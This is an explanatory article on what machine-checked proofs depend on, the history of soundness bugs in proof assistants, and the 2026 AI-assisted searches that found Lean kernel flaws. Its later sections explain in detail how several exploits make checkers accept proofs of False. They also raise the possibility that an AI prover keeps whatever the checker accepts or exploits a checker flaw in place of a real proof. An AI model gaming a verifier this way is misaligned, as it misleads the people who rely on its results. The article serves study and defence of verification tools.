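# Who checks the checker when AI writes both the specification and the proof

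## What does a machine-checked proof depend on?

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language so that a computer program can check each step against fixed rules of logic. Such programs date from 1968, when the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath. Mathematicians use its successors to settle whether a long argument holds. Engineers use them for formal verification, which means proving that software or hardware meets a precisely stated requirement. They have produced such proofs for an operating system, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols.

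People used to write nearly all of this material. In August 2026, a team of agents running Anthropic's model Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a widely used proof assistant (a program for writing and checking proofs). The work took eleven days and came to about 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Nobody is going to read all of those lines, so a reader who wants to rely on the result has to know which parts can safely go unread.

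### The parts, in one small example

Take a function that returns the larger of two natural numbers. In Lean, the function and the statement to prove about it look like this:

```
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a

theorem larger_correct (a b : Nat) :
  a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b ∧
  (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b)
```

The first two lines are the program. The rest is the specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. It requires the result to be at least a, at least b, and equal to a or b. (∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".) Only one function meets all three requirements. If a is larger, the result must be a, because b is less than a, and the same reasoning applies if b is larger. Without the last requirement, a function returning a + b would also pass.

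The proof has two cases. If a ≤ b, the program returns b; then a ≤ b by assumption, b ≤ b because every number is at most itself, and the result equals b. If a > b, the program returns a, and the same facts follow with the letters exchanged. Each step applies a rule of logic or an earlier theorem, so the proof ultimately depends on those rules and on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard axioms: one makes two statements equal when each implies the other, one supports treating related objects as equal, and one is a version of the axiom of choice. Users may add others, and The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that a false or inconsistent addition undermines every proof that rests on it. Lean therefore tracks the axioms behind each theorem. If an author fills a gap in the proof of `larger_correct` with the placeholder `sorry`, Lean lists an extra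 axiom for that theorem.

A machine-checked proof also depends on a model that gives the program a mathematical meaning. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (Regehr, 2011) lists this model as one part of a verification argument, along with the program, the property people have in mind, the formal version of that property, and the proof. The model is easy to overlook for `larger`, because Lean's own logic gives the function its meaning and Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit. A proof about a C version would need a mathematical model of C, where integers have a fixed width. Regehr gives the example of Jon Bentley, who proved a binary search correct in *Programming Pearls* and then translated it into C. Bentley had reasoned about C's integers as if they were mathematical integers, and in 2006 Joshua Bloch noticed that the C version fails on very large arrays because a sum overflows.

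*The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk, 2005) describes a division of labour in which the human supplies definitions, algorithms and proofs, and the machine checks that the definitions are well-formed and the proofs correct. A well-formed definition can still describe the wrong thing. For `larger`, the labour divides as follows.

| Part | In the example | Who supplies it | What checks it |
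|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | "the larger of two numbers" | A person | Nothing; it exists only informally |
| Specification | The three clauses | A person or an AI | The machine checks the form, a reader the meaning |
| Program | The definition of `larger` | A person or an AI | The proof, against the specification |
| Model | Unlimited numbers standing in for a computer's | Tool builders or the author | Testing and review |
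| Proof | The two cases | A person, an automated tool or an AI | The proof assistant |
| Axioms | Lean's standard three, at most | The designers of the logic; users can add more | The machine lists them, a reader accepts or refuses them |
| Compiler and hardware | Whatever runs `larger` | Vendors | Nothing in this proof |

### Why checking is easier than finding

To find a proof, the author has to guess which cases to split and which earlier theorems will help, and most guesses fail. Checking the finished proof involves no guessing. When the proof of `larger_correct` joins "the result is at least a" to "the result is at least b", the checker only confirms that the proof already contains both halves. Lean does this by treating a statement as a type (in the programmer's sense, like "integer" or "text") and a proof as an expression of that type. The kernel, the part of a proof assistant that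 accepts or rejects proofs, works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement the author claimed to prove.

Writing a proof takes far longer than checking it by machine. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) cites seL4, a verified microkernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel). As of 2009, it had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about half a person-day per line of C. According to Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of programs that check Lean proofs, the official kernel took about 34 minutes to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, as of late November 2026. The fastest entry took about one minute. The comparison is rough because the systems and proofs differ, but those differences could not plausibly account for a gap between minutes and 20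 person-years.

Kleppmann considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models because if a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. This protects only the proof, and Kleppmann expects the hard part to move to the specification.

### Two ways to build a checker

The software that finds proofs is large and changes often, so it certainly contains bugs. Proof assistants use one of two classic designs to stop those bugs from producing false theorems.

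Robin Milner's first proof checker, LCF, built at Stanford in 1972, stored every proof as a data structure and soon filled the machine's memory. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* recounts that for its successor in Edinburgh, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. That is safe only if nothing except a proof can produce a theorem. Milner therefore made "theorem" a protected data type, whose values only a fixed set of functions can create. Those functions are exactly the axioms and inference rules of the logic. One of them might take the theorems A and B and return the theorem "A and B", but none takes a bare statement and returns it as a theorem. The programming language ML, which Milner's group designed for this purpose, rejects any code that would bypass this restriction. Paulson's *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (2012) quotes the guarantee from the system's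 1979 manual that "all values of type thm must be theorems".

An automated procedure in such a system can try many ways to prove `larger_correct`, but to return the theorem, it must call the rule functions for every step of the two cases. If the procedure has a bug, it fails or proves a different true statement. Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants work this way.

The second design keeps the proof. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) distinguishes the proof script (the high-level instructions an author types) from the proof object (the complete derivation in the basic rules of the logic). Rocq and Lean both meet the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that a small independent program can check the proof object. Someone who distrusts the author, the automation and the proof assistant can therefore write a checker and run it on the proof object. They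 then need to trust only that checker and the logic.

This is realistic because the checker can be small. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) fits the core typing rules of Lean into a single figure, with the rules for user-defined data types as an extension. Nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust, has under 5,000 lines. Anthropic ran it and one other external checker on the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a checker, describes the job as taking more than an afternoon but within reach of amateurs. By late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 entries, several of them variants of one another, in languages including Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX.

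A checker's size matters because somebody has to read it. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) reports a remark by J Moore, who co-wrote the early prover NQTHM. Moore said that for years the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so anyone who wanted to believe those results would have done better to read the proofs than the program.

Both designs have drawbacks. An LCF-style system keeps no record of the proof, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that ran, although Isabelle can also produce proofs for a separate checking tool. Stored proof objects take up a great deal of memory. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) also objects that the systems that store them tend to build recursive functions and complex data types into the kernel. The HOL family derives these from a few axioms outside the kernel, where a programming mistake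 cannot make the logic contradictory. Paulson has worked on Isabelle for decades and is hardly neutral, but his point about kernel size is still valid. Both kinds of system have had soundness bugs, which let a checker accept something that does not follow.

### Why the code that builds proofs needs no trust

In either design, the kernel checks only the finished proof, however it was produced. Authors rely heavily on tactics, small programs that construct parts of a proof, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that a tactic can be arbitrarily complicated without adding to the code a user must trust. The same is true of a language model. The kernel checks Claude's proof of Mazur's theorem and a student's proof of `larger_correct` in the same way, as expressions with a claimed type.

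The guarantee applies in full only when the user exports the proof and checks it outside Lean. Inside Lean, the user also relies on the parser and on the elaborator, which translates what an author types into the kernel's language. Tactics are ordinary programs that can do anything on the computer where they run, including tampering with the check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category as a precaution, without making any claim about what AI systems intend.

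### The trusted base and the four links

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what people take it to mean: the checker, the axioms, the definitions, the specification, the model, the compiler and the hardware. Which of these matter depends on the claim. The compiler is irrelevant to `larger_correct` as a mathematical theorem. If the claim is about a running program, the user also trusts Lean's compiler, which translates the function into C, as well as the C compiler and any hand-written routines that replace Lean's definitions for speed.

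seL4 is one of the few projects that write down their trusted base. *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of ARM assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, correct hardware, correct management of the processor's caches, and devices that do not overwrite memory without going through the processor. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover attackers who measure how long operations take. For some processors, the compiler does not need to be trusted, because a separate tool verifies the compiled code. The project also assumes that its logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, but it advises worried readers to look at the hardware and low-level code first.

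Pollack says that believing a formal proof involves two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", has a formal answer that a machine can give. The second, "What theorem is it?", has no formal answer because it requires comparing the formal statement with what somebody has in mind. To answer it, Pollack argues, a person must read the statement, the outstanding assumptions, and every definition the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. The person can skip the intermediate lemmas, but must also trust the software that displays the items they read, since the kernel works on an internal form that nobody sees.

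Pollack was writing about mathematics. A claim about a real system needs more, and the sentence "this proof shows the system is safe" holds only if four links hold:

1. **The statement is faithful.** The specification says what its users meant by "safe".
2. **The model matches reality.** The real system behaves like the mathematical object in the proof. Bentley's binary search failed here.
3. **The proof follows from acceptable axioms.** There are no gaps, and no added assumption that a reader would refuse.
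4. **The checker worked.** When it accepted the proof, it was right to.

A failure in any link defeats the claim. Machine checking directly addresses the third link, and repeating the check with different programs addresses the fourth. Paulson considers formulating definitions and statements correctly the most important concern, especially for real-world problems. He cites computer security, where authors have often set up dubious models that favour the result they wanted.

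AI authorship can affect all four links, though how many depends on the project. In the Fermat proof, agents wrote 29,511 theorems, but a human wrote the goal, a single line about natural numbers, addition and powers. AI authorship there mainly affects the third link, where the kernel gives the most protection. In verified software, agents may write more of the links. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (De Moura, 2026) reports that ten AI agents built a small programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems covering properties such as memory safety. De Moura, who created Lean, wrote none of the roughly 7,400 lines of Lean code. Besides the proofs, the agents wrote the model and the statement, including the definition of the language and the formal meaning of "memory safety". AI can also write the checker. *AI-written Metamath verifier take II* (Goertzel, 2026) announced a checker for Metamath,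 another proof language, that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had completed from a human's unfinished version. Most of its roughly 70 new tests were also AI-generated, and Goertzel called the checker "plausibly correct".

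## How often have proof assistants accepted false proofs?

People usually demonstrate a soundness bug by getting the system to accept a proof of False, the statement that is never true. Every statement follows from False, so an author with that proof could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in one line. Rocq, Agda, Isabelle and Lean have all had soundness bugs, and most of the HOL family probably has too.

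### The record up to the end of 2025

Rocq's record is the best documented. Its developers keep a public file, Coq's *critical-bugs.md* (Coq is Rocq's former name), which covers the releases from 8.0 in 2004 to 8.20 in 2024. It has 49 fixed bugs and six that were still open. People often put Rocq's rate at about one soundness bug a year, but the fixed entries alone come to more than two. Some of these are memory errors or reporting faults, however, and the developers did not work out a proof of False for every one. The fixed entries fall into these groups:

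| Where the bug was | Fixed entries | What went wrong, typically |
|---|---|---|
| Fast computation | 19 | A shortcut for evaluating expressions disagreed with the definitions |
| Universe levels | 7 | The kernel lost a constraint on how types may refer to one another |
| Basic typing rules, including termination checks | 6 | The kernel examined the wrong variable |
| Library axioms | 6 | An axiom clashed with another axiom or with the kernel's rules |
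| Modules | 5 | A constraint disappeared when one module stood in for another |
| Primitive projections (fast access to the fields of a record) | 3 | A new feature escaped an existing check |
| Side effects, unsafe settings, saved files | 3 | Rocq did not report that an author had switched off a check, or trusted a malformed file |

Termination matters because a proof in Rocq is an expression, and expressions can be recursive. If an author could define a proof of False as "the proof of False I am now defining", every statement would become provable. The kernel therefore accepts a recursive definition only if each call works on a smaller piece of data than the one before. To check this, it tracks each variable using a number that counts outwards to the place where the variable was introduced. When an expression moves inside another definition, those numbers must increase. One part of the check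 left out that adjustment, probably from version 5.10 onwards, until Bruno Barras noticed in 2008.

A type of all types would allow a relative of Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. To prevent this, Rocq arranges types in universe levels and puts each type in a higher level than its members. Proof authors rarely write the levels themselves. The kernel collects inequalities between levels and checks that they can all hold together, and a single missing inequality may make a contradiction provable. In versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2, the kernel wrongly simplified "two levels above Set" to "one level above Set", where Set is a basic level.

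Constraints can also be lost between components that each work correctly. Rocq can check proofs in the background while the author keeps typing, and in versions 8.5 to 8.10 this could discard universe constraints. The fault did not arise when Rocq compiled a whole file in one go. In 2014 Enrico Tassi ran coqchk, a separate checker that comes with Rocq, on the Mathematical Components library and found that Rocq was not saving certain module constraints to disk.

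Agda, a proof assistant and programming language, has a public issue tracker with a label for proofs of False. In January 2026, 9 open issues and 74 closed ones had that label. The total is higher than Rocq's, but the label doesn't show how serious each case was or how unusual the code had to be to trigger it.

The HOL family has no comparable list, only opinions from insiders. In a thread that Matthias Schmalz started on the Isabelle mailing list, one contributor wrote that most HOL systems, and perhaps all, had at some point made errors in operations such as substitution. Such errors are easy to make. For example, "for every x there is a y different from x" is true of the natural numbers, so x can be replaced with any number. But if a program replaces x with the variable y, it gets "there is a y different from y", which is false. A correct kernel avoids this by renaming the inner variable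 first.

Paulson ranks HOL Light and HOL4 as the safest of the family. He says Isabelle has had more bugs, but still few, and "far fewer than certain other systems". His ranking is fairly credible because he is an Isabelle developer admitting that two rivals have done better, but it is an impression rather than a count. Makarius Wenzel, another long-time Isabelle developer, was blunter in a December 2016 passage that Kubota quotes. He warned that no LCF-style prover had been completely correct in recent decades and that anyone whose work depends on complete correctness should think again.

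According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel throughout its release history. Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than Rocq's, partly because of Rocq's bugs. For example, Lean's kernel generates a fixed recursion principle for each data type instead of using the kind of termination check described above. Lean 4 then added fast arithmetic on large numbers, more complex data types and primitive projections to the kernel, mostly for speed, and these additions introduced soundness bugs. Carneiro concludes that developers cannot avoid such bugs just by resolving to do better than an earlier system.

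### From a shortcut to a contradiction

Code for fast computation caused the largest group of bugs in Rocq's list, as well as an early bug in Lean 4. Lean defines natural numbers in unary, as zero, the successor of zero, and so on. Computing with large numbers in that form would be very slow, so the Lean 4 kernel uses ordinary compiled code for operations such as addition and division. This is safe only if the compiled code agrees with the definition for every input, which the kernel does not check.

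The two disagreed about division by zero. Lean defines the remainder of n divided by 0 as n, so the remainder of 1 divided by 0 is 1. The compiled routine returned 0. In January 2021, Himmel (2021), in *Contradiction?*, posted a proof of False that used this mismatch in a nightly build of Lean 4, and Carneiro shortened it to one line:

```
theorem proofOfFalse : False := Nat.zeroNeOne (Nat.modZero 1)
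```

The contradiction takes four steps:

1. `Nat.modZero 1` is a correct theorem from Lean's library. It states that 1 mod 0 equals 1.
2. `Nat.zeroNeOne` is also correct. Given a proof that 0 equals 1, it returns a proof of False.
3. The kernel has to decide whether the first theorem is the input that the second one needs. It compares "1 mod 0 = 1" with "0 = 1" by computing 1 mod 0, and the compiled routine returns 0.
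4. The two statements now look identical, so the kernel accepts the combination as a proof of False.

Lean reported that the proof used no axioms. This was accurate because every theorem in it was genuine. Carneiro found the faulty line of code within seven minutes of the post, and de Moura fixed it within eleven hours. De Moura noted that the routine for negative and positive integers probably had a similar mismatch, but that it could not affect proofs because the kernel did not use that routine.

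A Rocq bug from 2016 came from the way Rocq translated names. To compute quickly, Rocq can translate expressions into the programming language OCaml and compile them. Rocq allows names such as `α`, which the translator rewrote as `__U03b1_`. But a user could also choose `__U03b1_` as a name, which the translator left unchanged, so two different names in Rocq could become the same name in OCaml.

Suppose an author defines `α` as True, the statement that always holds, and `__U03b1_` as False. True has a trivial proof, which is also a proof of `α` by definition. The author then asks Rocq to compare `α` with `__U03b1_` using compiled code. The two names are identical after translation, so Rocq accepts the trivial proof as a proof of `__U03b1_`, which is by definition a proof of False, a contradiction. The translator needed a check that no two names could end up the same. Pierre Letouzey and Maxime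 Dénès found the problem, and Letouzey fixed it in May 2016.

In both cases the rules of the logic were fine, but the kernel had a second way of computing that did not match them. In *soundness bug*, Carneiro (2023) described a Lean function that reads a random byte and returns true or false depending on its value. Lean could run the compiled function once to prove that its value was false and again to prove that it was true. Each run had an even chance of giving the required answer, so the proof of a contradiction succeeded about one time in four. Lean again listed no axioms for the proof.

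Coqchk does not include Rocq's two fastest methods of computation, and the developers list it as unaffected by 16 of the 19 bugs in the fast-computation group. Rechecking a proof with it would have avoided most of those bugs, but the check would have been slower.

### What the counts can and cannot show

These numbers include only the bugs that people found, so they depend on how much people looked. Only six of the 49 fixes in Coq's list date from before 2014, but the earlier releases were not that much safer, because several bugs fixed later had been there for years. One of them, in a feature that lets the same data type work at several universe levels, was introduced in May 2006 and remained until August 2019. The count also depends partly on the work of a single developer, Gaëtan Gilbert, who found or helped to find 13 of the 55 fixed and open bugs.

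New features also introduce bugs. Four of the listed bugs entered with version 8.13, all involving arrays or floating-point numbers. This fits Paulson's objection to large kernels, but the bug counts cannot settle the dispute over kernel design, because the systems also differ in how many people use them and how openly their developers record bugs.

Comparisons between systems are weaker still because projects disagree about what counts as a soundness bug. Limperg (2023), in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, showed that a few lines of Lean code could add a bogus proof of False to Lean's table of accepted theorems without sending it to the kernel. Lean then treated the theorem as proved and reported no axioms. Kevin Buzzard, who was working on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, wondered how to answer someone who accused him of cheating that way. Patrick Massot and Carneiro did not call it a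 soundness issue, because the code bypassed the kernel's check and left the logic unaffected. Within a day, another participant had a prototype that caught the trick by sending every theorem through the kernel again.

That is a reasonable definition, but Rocq's developers use a broader one. Their list includes cases where Rocq fails to report that an author has switched off a safety check, and one open bug in coqchk that requires a specially crafted file and that they rate as no risk. Rocq's total would be smaller under Lean's definition, and Limperg's trick might well have been listed under Rocq's. The distinction hardly matters to someone who receives a proof from a stranger, because either way a false theorem looks genuine. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes soundness bugs as rare but not non-existent. The project settled about 22 million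 questions in algebra with more than fifty contributors, many of whom did not know one another, and it automatically ran two additional checkers on contributions before accepting them.

### Has a published theorem ever been withdrawn?

As of the end of 2025, no published theorem is known to have been withdrawn because of a kernel bug. In February 2016, a participant quoted in *Talk on Formal Verification*, a thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, knew of no published machine proof of a theorem that had turned out to be false. Another participant objected that people demonstrate prover bugs by proving a contradiction, so every such bug literally comes with a false theorem. But nobody publishes those theorems as mathematics. In the thread that Schmalz started, Paulson said he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had often seen poor models and axioms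 do so.

There are good reasons to expect this. Mathematicians usually formalise results that they already have grounds to believe, and most of the bugs need constructions that nobody would write by accident. After a fix, the maintainers of a large library recompile it, and a proof that relied on the bug would normally fail. Old projects that nobody recompiles have less protection. But not all the bugs were so obscure. On 32-bit computers, Rocq versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 multiplied large integers incorrectly, and the developers rated that bug critical because it made any calculation with Rocq's BigN library wrong. An honest user could have proved something false without noticing.

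Where Rocq's list gives a bug a risk rating, the rating is usually an estimate of how likely a user is to trigger the bug by chance. "Unlikely to be activated by chance" is reassuring if the proof's author is a mathematician who wants a true theorem, but much less so if the author is an AI system that tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever the checker accepts. In 2026, people also began using AI to look for such bugs deliberately.

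## What happens when AI looks for flaws in the checker?

At the start of 2026, Lean users were still finding these flaws by hand. On 4 January, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that gave the kernel a damaged piece of memory in place of a natural number. When the kernel compared it with an ordinary number, its fast arithmetic routines returned two contradictory answers. Two tools for rechecking Lean proofs, lean4checker and SafeVerify, also accepted the proof. A third, comparator, writes each proof out as text and reads it back in. This turned the damaged number into an ordinary one, so comparator rejected the proof.

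In the discussion that followed, Henrik Böving, who helped build comparator, explained that everyday Lean "assumes its user is kind and well intended" and takes shortcuts to run faster. He suspected that the same kind of attack would work on Rocq's kernel. Vlad Tsyrklevich, however, wondered whether anyone except the AI companies had reason to care if people gamed Lean proofs.

In March, Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False in several kernels, using roughly 72 hours of compute. The model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, Carneiro's Lean checker written in Lean. For comparison, Coq's list has 55 bugs from twenty years. The results can't be used to rank the systems, because the model had more expert hints for some kernels than for others. The model found nothing in Lean's official kernel, but a flaw was discovered there soon afterward.

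On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug in the official kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, who found the bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's kernel rejects a definition or theorem that contains a free variable, a variable that nothing in the definition or theorem introduces. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the kernel did not apply this check to opaque definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. Exploiting the bug required a malicious metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean while Lean processes a file. The developers did not see the bug as a new danger because such code already has more direct ways to corrupt a result and because the bug did not affect comparator.

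### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug appeared three days later and was more serious. The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that every starting number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof had no gaps, Lean listed no axioms for it, and nanoda accepted it too.

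On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported a kernel bug. The developers posted a fix one hour later. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to the kernel's handling of nested data types, which refer to themselves through another type. For example, an author might define a tree as a node that holds a list of trees, where "list" is a separate type with a parameter for what the list contains. The kernel generates an auxiliary type, in effect a copy of "list" for trees, and checks that copy.

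Some types have a phantom parameter, which none of their fields mention. The kernel dropped this parameter when it generated the auxiliary type, and never checked the expression the author had supplied for it. An author could supply one that broke the typing rules and use it to prove False. Ordinary Lean source code cannot do this because the elaborator checks the parameter first, so the disproof used a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel.

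Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. A projection is an expression that takes one field out of a record and names that record's type, and nanoda did not verify the name. The disproof put a projection with the wrong name in the one place that the official kernel did not inspect, so neither checker caught the error. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

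Nobody knows whether the AI model had seen Chen's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen it. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find the bug, which would explain why the two problems surfaced so close together. If the model had read the report, it combined a published flaw with a new one. Otherwise, it found flaws in two separate programs and wrote a single proof that exploited both, which would be a more worrying ability.

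The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that this bug, unlike Hulin's, also worked against comparator. Brossard used the flaw to prove that 0 equals 1, then sent an advisory to a security mailing list, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026). Leanchecker, which reruns the official kernel on a finished proof, also accepted the false proof. Brossard pointed out that the highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires a mathematical proof that the implementation matches its specification. Anyone who had used Lean for such a proof would need to recheck it with the fixed kernel. The flaw entered the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities on 20 August (VulnCheck, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, 2026).

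Brossard and VulnCheck say that the official kernel also failed to check the name in a projection, whereas de Moura describes that as a bug in nanoda. Lean 4.33.0 added a check on those names, but the release notes describe it as hardening, not a soundness fix. De Moura's account of the cause is probably more reliable, since it comes from the people who repaired the code.

The episode revived the argument about independent checkers. Paulson wrote on 30 July that he knew of no independent checker that had caught a soundness error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel, and that in the Collatz case the second checker had failed too. Tassi's use of coqchk in 2014 arguably counts as an example, although it exposed a fault in how Rocq saved files. De Moura, however, concluded that rechecking still works, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, but that users have to keep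 both programs up to date.

Some people also proposed restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could send such a definition to the kernel. De Moura called this misguided. An attacker can write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions no matter where they come from.

### Two rounds of fixes with OpenAI

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The first round led to six fixes. According to the Lean Language Reference, three closed soundness bugs, one closed a possible soundness bug, and two had no known effect on soundness. Of the three definite soundness bugs, only one also affected comparator. The kernel failed to recognise some universe levels that could simplify to Prop, the level for logical statements, where special rules apply. Another bug, similar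 to Rocq's name clash of 2016, let a user choose a name that the kernel also used internally for nested types. The third was in Lean's module system.

De Moura reported on 1 August, two days after Paulson's post, that Nanoda caught all of these mistakes. This partly answers Paulson, because Nanoda rejected proofs that the official kernel accepted, though the AI search had found the bugs.

Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove False. Lean's developers released the fixes on 21 August, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the causes in detail.

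One flaw was in the kernel's cache. The kernel often has to decide by computation whether two expressions are equal. Its test never calls different expressions equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. For example, it might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to confirm that A equals C. The cache grouped together expressions the kernel had found equal, so after comparing A with B and B with C, the kernel would also report that A equals C. That answer is correct, but it meant the result of a comparison could depend on which comparisons the kernel had already made. A specially constructed input exploited this inconsistency to make the kernel generate a recursion principle whose type disagreed with how the principle computed, and then derived False from it. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this flaw. Nanoda rejected both, as did lean-inductive-models,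 a new tool by Breitner.

Nanoda did worse on the next flaw. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must not let an author extract the number used in a proof that some number exists. Otherwise, one proof that used 0 and another that used 1 would make 0 equal to 1. The kernel therefore tests whether an expression is a statement before it lets an author extract data from a proof of it. When the kernel could not simplify the expression's type far enough to decide, the test returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression, and the kernel allowed the extraction. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof. The Lean Language Reference does not attribute this failure to an outdated version, so it is stronger evidence than Collatz that two separately written checkers can accept the same false proof. The developers believe that lean4lean does not have the flaw.

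The last of the three bugs was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on, so someone could read all of the kernel's typing rules and never find it. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free the memory once the object is no longer in use. The count had only 32 bits and could overflow. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use the overflow to make Lean free memory that the kernel was still using, and extend this into a proof of False. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

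The same release replaced an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers. The official portable Linux releases had used the old version, which had bugs that could make Lean unsound in rare cases. The kernel also began rejecting numbers larger than 128 MB, partly to keep its arithmetic within a well-tested range.

Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's release notes listed fixes for eight soundness bugs, including the ones in the runtime and the module system. The added complexity of Lean 4's kernel accounts for some of these, but so many were found at once partly because the search was much more thorough. The Collatz flaw was almost certainly already there in March, when Stérin's experiment found nothing, since Brossard lists all earlier versions of Lean 4 as affected.

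Only deliberately constructed input triggers any of the eight bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says that the last three matter for proofs from an untrusted source, but not for a project that only processes its own code.

### A proof that depended on the compiler

Engineers at the security company Trail of Bits were using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code-review procedure when they found a flaw in a low-level Lean function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) turns this flaw into a "proof" short enough to fit in one screenshot. It works like this:

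1. The proof asks for a one-byte piece of a string at an enormous position, far beyond the end.
2. By the function's logical definition, the result is the empty string, and Lean proves this by ordinary evaluation.
3. The compiled version of the function returns the whole original string, and Lean proves that too, by running the compiled code.
4. The same piece of text is now both empty and not empty, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the contradiction.

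The third step uses `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a question by compiling a program, running it and accepting the answer. It is useful for calculations that would take the kernel too long. The kernel does not repeat the calculation, so Lean records an extra axiom for it. When Trail of Bits listed the axioms behind the false theorem, Lean reported its three standard ones and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name.

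Trail of Bits therefore did not call this a kernel soundness bug. The mismatch is the same kind of bug as Himmel's division-by-zero bug of 2021, but Himmel's was inside the kernel, so Lean gave no warning. Here, a reader can list the axioms and reject the fourth one, but the blue checkmarks in the editor don't reveal the problem. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report. They fixed the mismatch itself five days after the report.

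An author who wants to mislead can do so without a bug like this, because Lean lets authors attach compiled code to a function without proving that the code matches the definition. In January's discussion, Hanson showed that an author could define a value as true, attach code that returns false, and use `native_decide` to derive a contradiction in a few lines. Anyone who accepts the axiom behind `native_decide` is trusting Lean's compiler and any such replacement code.

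The table covers the cases with a publicly reported cause. It includes Comparator because Comparator determines whether an attack still works when the proof is checked outside the author's copy of Lean.

| Flaw | Cause | What accepted the false proof | What rejected it or lacked the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged number (January) | The kernel assumed that every number in memory was valid | Official kernel, lean4checker, SafeVerify | comparator |
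| Opaque definitions (#14484) | Missing check for free variables | Official kernel | comparator |
| Collatz (#14576) | Unchecked phantom parameter | Official kernel, leanchecker, comparator, an outdated nanoda; lean4lean had the same flaw | Up-to-date nanoda |
| Universe levels (#14613) | The kernel did not recognise levels that could become Prop | Official kernel, comparator | nanoda |
| Module system (#14609) | A fault in the module system | Official kernel | nanoda, comparator |
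| Internal names (#14616) | A user's name could match one of the kernel's | Official kernel | nanoda, comparator |
| Comparison cache (#14806) | Answers depended on earlier comparisons | Official kernel | nanoda, lean-inductive-models |
| Test for statements (#14807) | An undecided case counted as "no" | Official kernel, nanoda | Probably lean4lean |
| Reference count (#14838) | A 32-bit counter overflowed | Official kernel, given enough memory | Kernels not built on Lean's runtime |
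| String function (#14717) | Compiled code disagreed with the definition | Lean, with an extra axiom | Anyone who refuses that axiom |

### Looking for bugs and exploiting them by accident

Stérin and Selsam set out to find bugs, and Trail of Bits was reviewing code. It would be different if a model tried to prove a theorem, failed, and exploited a flaw in the checker instead. The Collatz disproof was more of a demonstration. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in the launch of a company. The company uses Candle, a verified proof checker that Kumar co-wrote, so Kumar had an interest in showing that other checkers have holes.

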